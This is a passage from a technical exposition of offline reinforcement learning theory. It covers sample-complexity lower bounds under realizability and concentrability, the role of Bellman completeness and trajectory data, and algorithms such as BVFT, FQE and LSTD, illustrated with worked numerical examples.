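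An online learner can solve the same problem with d + 1 trials. It first tries an action along each of the d coordinate axes, scaled to length γ. For each action, the probability of reaching the intermediate state equals the corresponding entry of w. The learner then takes the action w and sees whether there is a reward. An offline dataset could include the first d actions, but nobody could choose the last one without seeing the results of the others. Zanette's count assumes that each trial reveals exact probabilities, so a real learner would have to repeat the trials to estimate them.

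If the oracle picks individual state-action pairs instead of policies to run, the exponential bound holds even when every policy's value function is linear. Experimental design would therefore not be enough in Zanette's family of problems, even with unlimited samples from the well-spread pairs whose existence the Kiefer–Wolfowitz theorem guarantees.

Zanette distinguishes two causes of failure. In the ten-level problem, extrapolation enlarges sampling noise, and enough data would eventually overcome it. The discounted families have no noise, but bootstrapping, which uses estimated next-state values as targets, can cancel the information in some feature directions. The learner effectively observes φ − γφ′, where φ′ is the feature vector of the next state-action pair, and these differences may not span all directions even if the vectors φ do. In the example with A and B, φ − γφ′ = 0.9 − 0.9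 · 1 = 0.

### How completeness stops the amplification

All-policy realizability does not imply completeness for a linear class, and Che notes that completeness does not imply all-policy realizability either. In the ten-level problem, suppose a candidate gives the last special state the value v. One level earlier, its Bellman update is v for each switching pair and v + 2r₀ for the special state, where the reward is 2r₀. But a linear function that gives the switching pairs v must give the special state 2v. These two values for the special state agree only if v is correct, that is, equal to 2r₀, so the Bellman update of any other v lies outside the class.

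Suppose v is too high by 0.01. The true Bellman update gives the special state an error of 0.01, because it only adds a reward to the next state's value. The regression gives it an error of 0.02, because the data doesn't include that state and the regression has to extrapolate.

With a complete class, the Bellman update is linear, so a regression that fits it well on data with good feature coverage fits it well everywhere. Errors from later levels still reach earlier ones, but they no longer grow. If each regression has a root mean squared error of e on the data, its error at any state-action pair is at most √8 · e, or about 2.8e, so over ten levels the errors add up to at most about 28e. Wang and colleagues note that, under completeness and feature coverage, earlier analysis gives a sample complexity polynomial in H, d, the accuracy and the smallest eigenvalue.

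Completeness also removes the uncertainty in the two-state example. The Bellman operator maps the zero function to the reward function, so a complete class must contain the reward function. The reward at A is 0 and A's feature is nonzero, so the reward function's weight must be 0, which makes the reward at B 0 too.

Amortila, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2026) give a general explanation in *A Unifying View of Coverage in Linear Off-Policy Evaluation*, using the matrix that best predicts the next pair's features from the current pair's features on the data. Without completeness, repeatedly applying this matrix can make the predicted features grow without limit, even though the real features never exceed length 1. In the two-state example, the feature rises from 0.9 to 1 in the data, so the fitted rule multiplies it by 1/0.9 at every step, which exactly cancels the discount. Under completeness,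 the matrix predicts the expected next features correctly everywhere, and none of its eigenvalues exceeds 1 in absolute value.

Wang and colleagues also prove a guarantee for least-squares evaluation that doesn't require completeness, provided the data resemble what the evaluated policy would produce. For each level they define a number C_h such that, in any direction, the features one step after that level's data vary at most C_h times as much as the features in the next level's data. Their bound on the squared error contains the product of these numbers. Over ten levels, the product is about 2.6 if each number is 1.1, but 1,024 if each is 2. In the ten-level construction each is at least 4, so the product exceeds a million.

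*A Complete Characterization of Linear Estimators for Offline Policy Evaluation* (2022) determines exactly when classical linear methods can identify a policy's value under realizability. One of these methods, least-squares temporal differences, solves the Bellman equation directly and can succeed without completeness.

### Missing states

These lower bounds prove that feature coverage is not an adequate substitute for concentrability when completeness fails. They do not settle Chen and Jiang's conjecture, which assumes a small concentrability coefficient C. Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues point out that feature coverage is strictly weaker than concentrability and that the hard examples rely on this difference.

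In the ten-level problem, every policy visits special states that the data never contain, so C is infinite. If instead 1% of the data on each level came from the special state, split evenly between its two actions, C would be at most 200. A thousand tuples from the first level would then almost certainly include at least one from its special state, where the reward is 0.5 in one version of the problem and 0 in the other. One such tuple would be enough to tell the two versions apart, which otherwise takes a million coin flips.

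The discounted example with A and B also depends on a missing state. If there are finitely many states and actions and C is finite, unlimited data are enough to identify an optimal policy, so this kind of failure cannot occur.

Zanette's result is harder to attribute to a poor dataset, because the oracle may choose any data. But a policy can choose any of infinitely many vector actions with certainty, and no data distribution can give every one of them at least some fixed positive probability. Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues conclude that no distribution satisfies concentrability in this family, so the environment itself rules out good coverage, as it does in Chen and Jiang's tree.

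Later positive results support this diagnosis. *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Learning in Offline RL* (Tkachuk, Weisz and Szepesvári, 2024) keeps the assumption that every policy's value function is linear, but replaces feature coverage with concentrability and requires complete trajectories. Its sample complexity is then polynomial in d, H and C, however many states there are. *Computationally Efficient Offline Policy Optimization with All-Policy Linear Realizability* (Zheng, 2026) gives an efficient algorithm for a similar setting, with one regression per time step.

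Proving the conjecture required finding a family of problems in which every algorithm fails even though the data include every reachable state and action in fair proportion.

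## Lower bounds with full coverage: realizability is not enough

In 2021, Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues constructed a family of MDPs in which any algorithm needs at least on the order of S^(1/3) samples, where S is the number of states, even though the data cover all reachable states and actions. The function class F has only two members and is realizable for every policy, and the concentrability coefficient C is at most 16. Because S can grow without limit while everything else stays fixed, no sample bound that is polynomial in C, ln|F|, the horizon and the accuracy can hold.

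This proves a stronger form of Chen and Jiang's conjecture, which concerned learners that observe only value profiles. The bound also applies to learners that observe the state itself.

### One decision and a hidden subset

Each MDP in the family has two actions, and the choice between them matters only in the start state. The safe action leads to a state W that gives a known reward forever. The risky action leads to one of a very large number of intermediate states, and from there either to X, where the reward is 1 at every step, or to Y, where it is always 0.

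A hidden fraction θ of the intermediate states are "planted". The risky action leads to a planted state chosen uniformly at random. A planted state leads to X with probability α and to Y otherwise. An unplanted state leads to another state, Z, with probability β and to Y otherwise. No policy can reach an unplanted state, so none can reach Z.

Z pays α/β at every step. Since β · (α/β) = α, an unplanted state is worth exactly as much as a planted one.

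The family contains a low version and a high version of the problem, named after the value of the risky action. Each version includes one MDP for every possible planted subset of the right size. With γ = 0.9, the numbers are:

| | Low version | High version |
|---|---|---|
| Planted fraction θ | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Probability α of X from a planted state | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Probability β of Z from an unplanted state | 3/4 | 1/2 |
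| Reward in Z | 1/3 | 1 |
| Value of every intermediate state | 2.25 | 4.5 |
| Value of the risky action | 2.03 | 4.05 |
| Value of the safe action | 3.04 | 3.04 |

The learner should play safe in the low version and take the risk in the high version. A wrong choice costs about 1.01.

Because later actions make no difference, every policy has the same Q-function in a given MDP. That function also doesn't depend on which states are planted, since all intermediate states have the same value. The family therefore has only two Q-functions, f_low and f_high, and the class containing both satisfies all-policy realizability.

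One eighth of the data come from the start state, half from the intermediate states in equal proportions, and one eighth each from W, X and Y. None come from Z. Both actions are equally common in every state that appears.

At every time step, the probability that a policy visits a state-action pair is at most 16 times that pair's share of the data. At the first step, a policy can choose one action with certainty, and that pair makes up 1/16 of the data, so the ratio can reach 16. At the second step, the risky action leads to each planted state with probability at most 4/N, where N is the number of intermediate states, because at least a quarter of them are planted. Each pair of an intermediate state and an action makes up 1/(4N) of the data, so the ratio is at most 16. From then on, the process is in W, X or Y, where each pair makes up 1/16 of the data, so the ratio is at most 16 there too.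 The data don't have to cover Z, because no policy reaches it.

### The same frequencies in both versions

The learner only has to find out whether α is 1/4 or 1/2. Over all the data from intermediate states, the next state is

- X with probability θα, which is 1/2 · 1/4 = 1/8 in the low version and 1/4 · 1/2 = 1/8 in the high version;
- Z with probability (1 − θ)β, which is 1/2 · 3/4 = 3/8 in the low version and 3/4 · 1/2 = 3/8 in the high version;
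- Y with the remaining probability, 1/2 in both versions.

These frequencies reveal only the product θα. To recover α, the learner would need to know the planted fraction, and it cannot tell planted states from the others by looking at them. The function class doesn't help, because each candidate gives all intermediate states the same value. Rewards don't help either, because the versions differ only in the reward of Z.

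The learner could make progress if states appeared more than once. Suppose there are a million intermediate states and the dataset has 1,000 tuples. About 500 tuples start in intermediate states, and the chance that any two of them start in the same state is only about 12%. About 62 tuples record the risky action, and each reveals one planted state. The chance that any of these planted states is also the starting state of one of the 500 tuples is about 3%.

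With 100,000 tuples, the learner would find about 300 such matches. Each match shows where a known planted state led, so the learner could tell whether a quarter or half of those states led to X. The number of matches grows with the square of the number of tuples, so on the order of √S tuples are enough to solve this family. The theorem's S^(1/3) may therefore not be the exact requirement, but the exact requirement grows with the number of states.

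Standard algorithms fail here because the frequencies are equal. FQI keeps whichever candidate it starts with. Starting from f_low, the average regression target in the intermediate states is 0.9 · (1/8 · 10 + 3/8 · 10/3) = 2.25, which is the value f_low already gives them. Starting from f_high, the average target is 0.9 · (1/8 · 10 + 3/8 · 10) = 4.5, which is the value f_high already gives them. Minimizing the naive squared loss always selects f_low, because the loss on the intermediate states is about 8.4 for f_low and 20.3 for f_high in both versions.

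### Why no algorithm can do better

To cover all algorithms, the proof treats the planted subset as random. It averages the distribution of the whole dataset over all planted subsets, once for the low version and once for the high version, and compares the two averages. If every event has similar probabilities under both, no algorithm can reliably tell the versions apart.

Foster and colleagues compare both averages with a reference MDP in which every intermediate state leads to X, Y and Z with probabilities 1/8, 1/2 and 3/8. They measure the distance from the reference with the χ²-divergence, which depends on how much two randomly chosen planted subsets overlap. In the low version, each pair of subsets contributes the factor (1 + 0.375x)^n, where x is the relative amount by which their overlap exceeds the expected overlap. If the average of this factor over all pairs were exactly 1, the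 dataset would have the same distribution as in the reference MDP.

Two random halves of a million states share 250,000 states, give or take about 250, so x is typically around 0.001. With n = 1,000 tuples, the average factor is still only about 1.07.

In general, for n up to (S − 5)^(1/3)/20, the probabilities of any event under the two averages differ by at most 1/2, so when γ = 0.9 every algorithm has an expected loss of at least 0.25 on some MDP in the family. The constants are weak, since ruling out 1,000 samples this way takes about eight trillion states, but the lower bound on the sample size still settles the conjecture because it grows with S.

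The argument also works for other parameter values, as long as θα and (1 − θ)β are the same in both versions and the safe action's value lies between the two values of the risky action. It doesn't need an infinite horizon, since three time steps are enough. Estimating the value of the risky policy is just as hard as choosing between the actions, so the bound also applies to policy evaluation. If the process enters the construction with probability ε and otherwise earns nothing, reaching an accuracy proportional to ε takes on the order of S^(1/3)/ε samples.

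### Data that make the problem harder

If the dataset contained only reachable states, all tuples from intermediate states would start in planted ones. A hundred such tuples would normally be enough to tell whether X follows a quarter or half of the time. Adding tuples from unplanted states makes this simple estimate unreliable, even though no policy reaches those states.

Foster and colleagues call this strong over-coverage, meaning that the data include states no policy can reach. They credit Tengyang Xie and Nan Jiang with noticing, earlier in 2021, that such data can mislead certain algorithms. The new theorem shows that no algorithm can avoid the problem in general. The concentrability coefficient C does not measure over-coverage, because it limits only how rare reachable states may be in the data.

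An online learner can solve the same problem by trying the risky action a hundred times and counting how often it ends up in X, so the number of trials does not depend on S. Both candidates are linear in two features, the values of f_low and f_high. The gap between online and offline learning can therefore be arbitrarily large even with two features, whereas in Zanette's result it grew with the number of features.

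A simulator that let the learner restart from the states in the dataset would also help, because the learner could then draw several next states from the same intermediate state. With such a simulator, all-policy realizability and a bounded C are known to be enough.

### How completeness fails

The two candidates look consistent because their Bellman errors cancel on average across the intermediate states. Suppose the high version is the true one, and apply its Bellman operator to the wrong candidate, f_low, which values X at 10, Y at 0 and Z at 10/3:

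- In a planted state, the result is 0.9 · (1/2 · 10 + 1/2 · 0) = 4.5.
- In an unplanted state, it is 0.9 · (1/2 · 10/3 + 1/2 · 0) = 1.5.

A quarter of the states are planted, so the average is 2.25, which is the value f_low gives every intermediate state. But the function itself takes different values on planted and unplanted states, so it reveals the hidden subset. Neither f_low nor f_high distinguishes planted from unplanted states, so the class is not complete.

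Adding a second class G could restore completeness. But the learner must choose G before it knows which states are planted, so G needs a separate function for every possible planted subset. With a million intermediate states, the low version alone has about e^693,000 subsets. In general, ln|G| grows in proportion to S. The minimax algorithm's sample bound grows in proportion to ln|G|, so its guarantee still holds but requires on the order of S samples.

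The same count explains how the construction avoids the obstacle that Chen and Jiang had found, an algorithm that uses the family as its set of candidate models. The logarithm of the family's size is also of order S, while ln|F| is only ln 2, so a class of just two value functions can be compatible with a number of different dynamics that is exponential in S.

Realizability is enough under the stronger condition of push-forward concentrability, but that condition also fails in this family, because unplanted states lead to Z and the data never contain Z.

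### Data produced by a policy

The result might depend on the unnatural dataset, which includes states that no policy can reach. Foster and colleagues therefore proved a second theorem for data collected by running a policy, which never include such states.

The unplanted states in the original family can't simply be made reachable, because Z would then be reachable too, and a bounded C would force the data to include Z, where the reward immediately reveals the version. The new construction puts further layers of intermediate states in front of Z, each layer with its own hidden subset. In each of the L layers, planted states lead to X or Y. Unplanted states lead to the planted states of the next layer or to Y, and they lead to Z only in the last layer.

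The risky action leads directly to X or Y with total probability 1/2, to layer 1 with probability 1/4, to layer 2 with probability 1/8, and so on, and directly to Z with the remaining probability 1/2^(L+1). Within a layer, every state is equally likely. The data come from the first two time steps of a policy that chooses actions at random.

In this dataset, one tuple in 8 · 2^L starts in Z, while C is at most 32L. With 20 layers, C is at most 640, but only one tuple in about 8.4 million shows the reward of Z. Without that reward, the learner faces the same problem in the last layer as in the original family and cannot determine that layer's value. It therefore cannot determine the value of the layer before, which leads to the last one, and so on back to the start.

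The resulting lower bound is of order

min{ S^(1/3)/(log S)², 2^(C/32), 2^(1/(1−γ)) }.

So an algorithm needs a number of samples that is polynomial in the number of states or exponential in either C or the effective horizon. Again, there are two candidate functions and all-policy realizability holds. The guaranteed loss is a fixed amount, which is smaller than in the first theorem, where it is a fixed share of the largest possible return.

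Every state in these data is reachable at some time step, but not at every one. At the first step, the risky action leads to both planted and unplanted states, but the only layer states reachable at the second step are planted ones. Foster and colleagues call this weak over-coverage, because data from one time step include many states that no policy can reach at another.

### Whole trajectories and merged states

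Both theorems assume separate tuples (s, a, r, s'), and Foster and colleagues left open whether complete trajectories would help. Trajectories would solve the problem in their constructions because later actions have no effect. The return of any trajectory that begins with the risky action is therefore an unbiased sample of that action's value, whatever policy collected the data.

Jia, Rakhlin and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Role of State Aggregation and Trajectory Data*, proved that trajectories do not help in general. They studied how to evaluate a given policy π over H time steps with a function class that must contain Q^π but need not contain the value functions of other policies.

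Their analysis begins with states that the function class cannot distinguish, meaning that every candidate gives them the same values. In a large state space, the data rarely contain the same state twice, so the learner can do little better than merge such states into groups. The merged problem has its own transition probabilities. For groups A and B, the probability of moving from A to B under π is

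Σ μ(x,π(x)) · P(B|x,π(x)) / Σ μ(x,π(x)),

where both sums run over the states x in A. This is the average behavior of the states in A, weighted by how often each occurs in the data with π's action. Following π in this aggregated model gives each group a probability at each time step. The aggregated concentrability coefficient is the largest ratio between these probabilities and those in the data, leaving out groups whose combined probability is too small to affect the estimate.

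If we merge the intermediate states in the first family, the risky action leads to Z with probability 3/8. The data never contain Z, so the aggregated coefficient is infinite, while the ordinary coefficient is 16.

Jia and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds, in terms of the aggregated coefficient C, on the worst-case number of samples needed for policy evaluation. Given any transition model, grouping and data distribution, they build a set of problems with two candidate functions and nearly the same ordinary coefficient. Estimating the policy's value to within ε on these problems takes at least about C/ε samples, up to logarithmic factors. They replace each state with a large set of possible observations, similar to the camera images in Chen and Jiang's mazes, so that the learner can't recognize the state.

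The aggregated coefficient can be exponentially larger than the ordinary one even when a single policy collects the data. In one example, each time step has three states, 1, 2 and 3, and the function class cannot distinguish states 1 and 2. The evaluated policy always takes an action that moves the process from state 1 to 2 and from 2 to 3, and keeps it in state 3 once there, so the process is in state 3 from the third time step on. The policy that collects the data takes this action with probability only 1/H². It usually takes an action that keeps the process in state 1 or 2 with probability 1/2 and otherwise moves it to state 3.

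At least half of the data at every time step come from state 3, and the ordinary coefficient is of order H³. But state 1 is much more common in the data than state 2, so the merged group behaves almost like state 1, from which the evaluated policy stays in the group. With H = 20, the aggregated model gives the group a probability of at least 13% at the tenth step. The real probability is zero, and only about 0.1% of the data at that step come from the group. The gap between the aggregated probability and the group's share of the data grows exponentially with H, so the number of samples needed to evaluate the policy from separate tuples also grows at least exponentially, as 2^Ω(H).

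### Turning tuples into trajectories

This example would still fail if the data contained trajectories, because they show what happens after the evaluated policy's action is taken twice in a row. From state 1, taking it twice always leads to state 3. The data-collecting policy does so with probability 1/H⁴, or once in 160,000 attempts for H = 20, which is small but not exponentially small in H.

Jia and colleagues remove this information by stretching each time step into K copies. In every copy except the last, the data-collecting policy chooses between two actions with equal probability. One leaves the state unchanged, and the other replaces it with a fresh draw from the original data's state distribution at that time step. Unless the policy leaves the state unchanged K − 1 times in a row, the state in the last copy is independent of everything before it. With K = 21, the probability of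 such a run is about one in a million.

The evaluated policy always chooses "unchanged", so passing through the copies does not affect its value. The ordinary concentrability coefficient at most doubles.

The trajectories of the stretched problem therefore contain almost no more information than separate tuples from the original. Someone with only such tuples can string them together into trajectories that look almost exactly like real ones. An algorithm that could evaluate the policy efficiently from trajectories could then do so from tuples, which would contradict the earlier lower bound. So the number of trajectories required is also 2^Ω(H), with two candidate functions and a coefficient of order H³. This version of the theorem is for a finer accuracy, of order 1/H.

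### When trajectories do help

Tkachuk, Weisz and Szepesvári (2024) proved a guarantee for learning a policy from trajectories, assuming that every policy's value function is linear in known features. Tkachuk, Szepesvári and Tan (2025, revised 2026) proved a similar guarantee for policy evaluation and improved the earlier rate in *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Policy Evaluation in Fixed-Horizon Offline RL*.

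Completeness can fail even when every policy has a linear value function. One reason is that the choice of action doesn't matter in some states. Suppose a state has two actions. "Up" gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, while "down" gives a reward of 0.5 and leads to a state worth another 0.5. Both actions are worth 1, so a single shared feature represents their values correctly. But if a candidate value function assigns 0 to the later state, its Bellman update is 1 for "up" and 0.5 for "down", and no weight on the shared feature can produce both values.

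The remedy is to skip such states, an idea from earlier work by Weisz and colleagues on online learning. The range of a state is the largest difference in value between two of its actions under any policy. If the range is below a small threshold t, the choice of action there hardly matters, so the learner can accept whatever the data-collecting policy did. Once the learner skips all states with a small range, the remaining problem is a low-rank MDP with linear rewards, for which linear functions are complete. Skipping changes a policy's value by at most H·t.

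The regression target for a state-action pair is then the sum of the rewards up to the next state that the learner does not skip, plus the estimated value of that state. For technical reasons, the learner skips some states only with a certain probability. For example, if it skips the next state with certainty, the one after that with probability 0.7, and the third not at all, the target is

0.3 · (two rewards + value of the second state) + 0.7 · (three rewards + value of the third state).

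Computing this target requires several consecutive states from the same trajectory, which separate tuples do not provide. In Foster and colleagues' first family, every state after the start has a range of zero. The learner would skip all of them, so the target for the risky action would be the observed return.

The states with a small range are not known in advance, and identifying them seems at least as hard as solving the original problem. The learner therefore tries many possible skipping rules, each described by about Hd² parameters, where d is the number of features. For each rule, it runs a sequence of regressions and discards the rule if the data leave the resulting values too uncertain.

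To learn a policy, the algorithm then picks the rule with the highest estimated value in the start state. This is safe because each remaining estimate is close to the value of a real policy, which cannot exceed the optimum, and the correct rule falls short of the optimum by at most H·t.

When the task is to evaluate a given policy, the highest estimate can't be used to choose the rule. Tkachuk and colleagues instead pick the rule for which replacing the policy's actions in skipped states changes the estimated values least, on average over the data. Unlike the method for learning a policy, this comparison requires knowing the policy that collected the data.

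The table below lists the number of trajectories in each of the three guarantees, up to constant and logarithmic factors. The last column uses C = 16, H = 10, d = 2 and ε = 1, with a largest possible return of 10.

| Task | Trajectories | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Learning a policy, 2024 | C⁴H⁷d⁴/ε² | 1.0 × 10¹³ |
| Learning a policy, improved rate | C³H⁷d³/ε² | 3.3 × 10¹¹ |
| Evaluating a policy | C⁵H⁷d³/ε² | 8.4 × 10¹³ |

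These numbers are far too large to be practical advice, but unlike the lower bounds, they are polynomial in the horizon and do not depend on the number of states.

### Which assumption makes the difference

The exponential lower bound and the positive result for policy evaluation both assume trajectory data and a bounded concentrability coefficient. Linearity doesn't explain why the results differ, because any class of two functions is linear in two features. Coverage probably doesn't explain it either. Jia and colleagues state their coverage condition only for the evaluated policy, but in their three-state example the coefficient is of order H³ for every policy.

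Tkachuk and colleagues point out that the results differ because they assume different forms of realizability. The lower bound assumes only that the class can represent the evaluated policy's value function, while the positive result assumes that every policy's value function is linear in the features. Under the stronger assumption, every policy has the same value at any two state-action pairs with identical features. Under the weaker one, two such pairs may have the same value for the evaluated policy but very different values for other policies.

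Neither trajectory data nor all-policy realizability is enough without the other, since the lower bound for separate tuples holds even when the class contains every policy's value function. Liu and colleagues also give a lower bound for learning a policy from trajectories when the class is only guaranteed to contain Q*, but their data cover only the optimal policy.

The positive results also depend on having few features. Any finite class F can be made linear by using each of its members as a feature, but then d equals |F|, and the number of trajectories needed grows polynomially in |F| rather than in ln|F|.

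Another limitation is that Tkachuk and colleagues know of no efficient way to carry out either of their methods, because the targets involve products of skipping probabilities and the set of acceptable solutions is not convex. Zheng's 2026 algorithm learns a policy in a similar setting without searching such a set.

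## Dropping completeness: what stronger coverage or reweighting buys

Foster and colleagues proved that realizability and ordinary concentrability alone are not enough for any algorithm. Their result does not rule out guarantees under a stricter coverage condition, or when completeness fails only to a limited degree. Xie and Jiang (2021), in *Batch Value-function Approximation with Only Realizability*, assume stricter coverage. Under that assumption, their algorithm, the batch value-function tournament (BVFT), learns a nearly optimal policy with any finite function class that contains Q*.

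### Comparing two candidates at a time

Realizability is enough for function classes that divide the state-action pairs into groups and give each group a single value. One could convert any other class to this form by grouping the pairs on which every candidate function is nearly constant, but this would usually create far too many groups. If we round values to ten levels, two functions create at most 100 groups, while 20 functions can create 10^20.

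BVFT therefore handles only two candidates at a time. To test a candidate f against an opponent f′, it takes these steps:

1. Round the values of both functions to a fixed grid.
2. Put two state-action pairs in the same group if f has the same rounded value on both, and f′ does too.
3. In each group, average the targets r + γ · max over a' of f(s',a') over the data. The result is the projected Bellman update of f, the best fit to the targets among functions that are constant on the groups.
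4. Score f by the root mean squared difference between f and this update on the data.

A candidate's final score is its highest score against any opponent. BVFT outputs the greedy policy of the candidate with the lowest final score.

In the one-state problem, the candidates (0, 0) and (9, 10) put left and right in separate groups. The projected update of (0, 0) is (0, 1), so its score is about 0.71 if the data are evenly split. The update leaves (9, 10) unchanged, so that candidate scores 0 and is selected. FQI, by contrast, can get stuck at (0, 0).

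Most comparisons in a large class are between two wrong candidates, and their scores may mean little. This does no harm, because only the winner's score against Q* matters. Q* scores close to zero against every opponent, so the winner, which has the lowest worst score, must also score low against every opponent, including Q*.

### Why only Q* survives a comparison with Q*

The projected update is the exact Bellman operator of an averaged MDP, in which each state-action pair has the data-weighted average reward and transition probabilities of its group. Like any Bellman operator, the update is a contraction (it multiplies the largest difference between two functions by at most γ), so it leaves exactly one function unchanged.

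If Q* is one of the two candidates, that function is Q*, apart from rounding. All pairs in a group then have the same Q* value, so averaging within the group preserves Q*, just as merging states with the same value profile does. The update changes any other function, and a function that changes by at most e everywhere is within e/(1−γ) of Q* everywhere.

When both candidates are wrong, the update is still a contraction, but the function it leaves unchanged need not be Q*.

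### Where push-forward concentrability enters

BVFT cannot measure the largest change, only the average change on the data. Its proof therefore has to carry errors from one distribution to the next, as the proof for FQI does. Writing T_φ for the projected update and ignoring rounding, the central inequality is

‖f − Q*‖_ν ≤ √C · ‖f − T_φ f‖_μ + γ · ‖f − Q*‖_ν′.

Here ν′ is the distribution one step after ν in the averaged MDP. Averaging can create paths that no policy can follow in the real MDP, so ordinary concentrability does not ensure that the data cover ν′.

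Push-forward concentrability limits every transition probability P(s'|s,a) to C_S · μ(s'). Any average of these probabilities is within the same limit, so the averaged MDP satisfies the condition whatever the grouping. Xie and Jiang also apply the limit to the starting distribution and require the data to give each action a probability of at least 1/C_A in every state. Their coefficient C is C_S · C_A.

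They give a small example of what can happen under ordinary concentrability. In the start state, action 1 gives a reward of 1 and nothing afterward, while action 2 has value 1.9. Another state, U, gives a reward of 1 and leads to a state U′, which has value 0. No policy can reach U or U′ from the start. The data contain U but not U′.

A wrong candidate could give U′ the value 10 and both U and action 1 the value 7. Q* also gives U and action 1 equal values, 1 each, so BVFT puts them in the same group. With γ = 0.9, the candidate's target is 1 for action 1 and 1 + 0.9 · 10 = 10 for U. U has twice as much data as action 1, so the group's average is (1 + 10 + 10)/3 = 7, which is the value the candidate assigns to both. The candidate therefore scores 0, as Q* does. If BVFT selects it, the policy takes action 1 and earns 1 instead of 1.9. Deleting the data from U would remove the problem.

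A learner could still solve this example by counting transitions, but Foster and colleagues' family has too many states for that. BVFT also fails there, because it merges the intermediate states into a group that leads to the unrecorded state Z, and both candidates score 0. If Z made up 1% of the data, push-forward concentrability would hold with C = 200, and 500 tuples would almost certainly reveal Z's reward and show which candidate is correct. BVFT's guarantee is compatible with the lower bound because this stricter condition excludes the hard family.

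The proof still fails if we only require the data to come from a real policy. Xie and Jiang describe a sequence of states in which such data have a small ordinary concentrability coefficient, yet later states appear exponentially more often in the averaged MDP than in the data. With one choice of parameters, the twentieth state appears about 8,200 times as often. Jia and colleagues later proved that a gap of this kind can make every algorithm fail.

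Push-forward concentrability is stricter than BVFT needs. Suppose there is only one action and the data follow a stationary distribution, so taking one more step leaves it unchanged. Averaging transitions with the data's own weights preserves this distribution, so the data cover the averaged MDP perfectly. But if every state always leads back to itself, the push-forward coefficient is at least the number of states.

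The condition is easiest to meet when transitions are noisy. Suppose each action selects one of d hidden factors at random, and each factor has its own fixed distribution over next states. If the data mix these d distributions evenly and all actions are equally common, C is at most d times the number of actions. This is a type of low-rank MDP, for which a linear class over the right features is complete, but BVFT can be used without knowing those features.

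### What BVFT costs

With probability at least 1−δ, BVFT comes within ε·V of the optimal return if n is of order

C² · ln(|F|/δ) / (ε⁴(1−γ)⁸),

up to logarithmic factors. This is the bound for FQI under completeness with everything except the logarithm squared. For C = 10, a million functions, δ = 0.05, ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the formula gives about 1.7 × 10¹⁵ samples, ten million times as many as for FQI. The push-forward coefficient is also usually larger than the ordinary one, so the real gap may be wider.

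The extra factor comes from having to estimate a separate average for each group. The rounding must be fine enough to keep the result accurate, and in this example two functions can then create up to 2.6 billion groups.

If the class contains only an approximation of Q*, with error at most ε_F, the loss can grow by (4 + 8√C)ε_F/(1−γ)². In the example, an error of 0.001 could add 2.9 to the loss, when the maximum possible return is 10.

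The tournament also becomes impractical to compute when there are many candidates, since a million candidates require a trillion comparisons. It needs little computation for a handful, so it can help choose among value functions that other algorithms have already trained.

BVFT was also relevant to the search for lower bounds. Chen and Jiang's conjecture was still open when Xie and Jiang published BVFT. Xie and Jiang pointed out that a tournament can extend a method for two candidates to a whole class, so if the conjecture was true, a hard family with only two candidates, like the one Foster and colleagues later constructed, might be enough to prove it.

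### Solving the equation instead of iterating

For policy evaluation with a linear class, completeness can fail without any need for stricter coverage of this kind. Let φ be the features of a recorded state-action pair and φ′ the features of the next pair, with the next action chosen by the evaluated policy. With unlimited data, each round of FQE changes the weights θ by the rule

θ_{k+1} = Aθ_k + b, where A = γ · (average of φφᵀ)⁻¹ · (average of φφ′ᵀ),

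and b is the result of regressing the reward on φ. Under realizability, the correct weights satisfy θ = Aθ + b. Least-squares temporal differences (LSTD) solves this equation directly instead of iterating.

*A Complete Characterization of Linear Estimators for Offline Policy Evaluation* shows that FQE and LSTD need different conditions. FQE works if every eigenvalue of the matrix A is below 1 in absolute value, a condition called stability. If an eigenvalue exceeds 1 in absolute value, the variance of FQE's estimate grows exponentially with the number of rounds. LSTD needs only that I − A be invertible, or equivalently that 1 is not an eigenvalue of A.

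Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's two-state example meets LSTD's condition but not FQE's. With evenly split data, A = 6γ/5, which is 1.14 at γ = 0.95. Each FQE iteration multiplies w by 1.14, so FQE diverges, while LSTD solves w = 1.14w and gets the correct answer, w = 0.

At γ = 5/6, however, A is 1 and the equation becomes w = w. Every weight satisfies it, so LSTD fails as well. The paper proves that without invertibility, a broad class of estimators based on averages of features and rewards must fail, even with infinite data. This result is narrower than an information-theoretic lower bound, because a learner that can tell the two states apart could still count transitions.

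LSTD also becomes unreliable when I − A is nearly singular. Its error bound contains the factor 1/σ², where σ is the smallest singular value of I − A after rescaling the features to have unit covariance. In the two-state example, σ is the distance between A and 1, so the factor is about 51 at γ = 0.95 and more than 15,000 at γ = 0.84.

Completeness implies stability when the data cover every feature direction. A small enough shift between the recorded features and the next ones also implies stability. In every direction, the next features must vary less than 1/γ² times as much as the recorded ones, or about 1.11 times at γ = 0.95. In the two-state example, the ratio of next to recorded variation is 1.6 when the data are split evenly between the states. It is 1.04 when 5% of the data come from state 1, and FQE converges on that dataset.

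### Completeness as a matter of degree

LSTD's condition applies only to linear classes. Zanette's *When is Realizability Sufficient for Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* proposed a measure in 2023 that applies to any class. Earlier bounds for the minimax algorithm included the inherent Bellman error as a separate term that did not shrink with more data. Zanette observed that this term depends on the worst function in the class, while the algorithm ends up near the true value function. Under realizability, Tf lies close to the class when f has a small Bellman error, because f is in the class and is then close to Tf.

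The incompleteness factor β compares the two distances. It is the largest value, over all f in F, of

(distance from Tf to the nearest function in F) / (distance from Tf to f),

with both distances measured as root mean squares on the data. Since f is one of the functions in F, β cannot exceed 1. It is 0 under completeness.

Suppose the minimax algorithm uses F for both of its classes. With unlimited data, the score of f is then its squared Bellman error minus the squared distance from Tf to F. The second term is at most β² times the first, so the score is at least (1 − β²) times the squared Bellman error. If β is below 1, a small score therefore guarantees a small Bellman error. For a finite class, the error in the estimated return is at most of order

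1/(1−γ) · 1/(1−β) · √(C · ln(|F|/δ) / n).

Incompleteness now multiplies the statistical error instead of adding an error that more data can't remove. With β = 0.7, the bound is 3.3 times as large as under completeness, so guaranteeing the same accuracy takes about 11 times as much data. The coefficient C here compares Bellman errors instead of probabilities.

In the two-state example with evenly split data and γ = 0.95, the Bellman update of the function with weight w = 1 lies 0.64 from that function and 0.60 from the nearest function in the class. The ratio of the second distance to the first is 0.94 for every non-zero weight, so β = 0.94 and 1/(1−β) is about 16. The minimax score is 0.049w², which is smallest at the correct weight, w = 0, even though FQE diverges on the same data.

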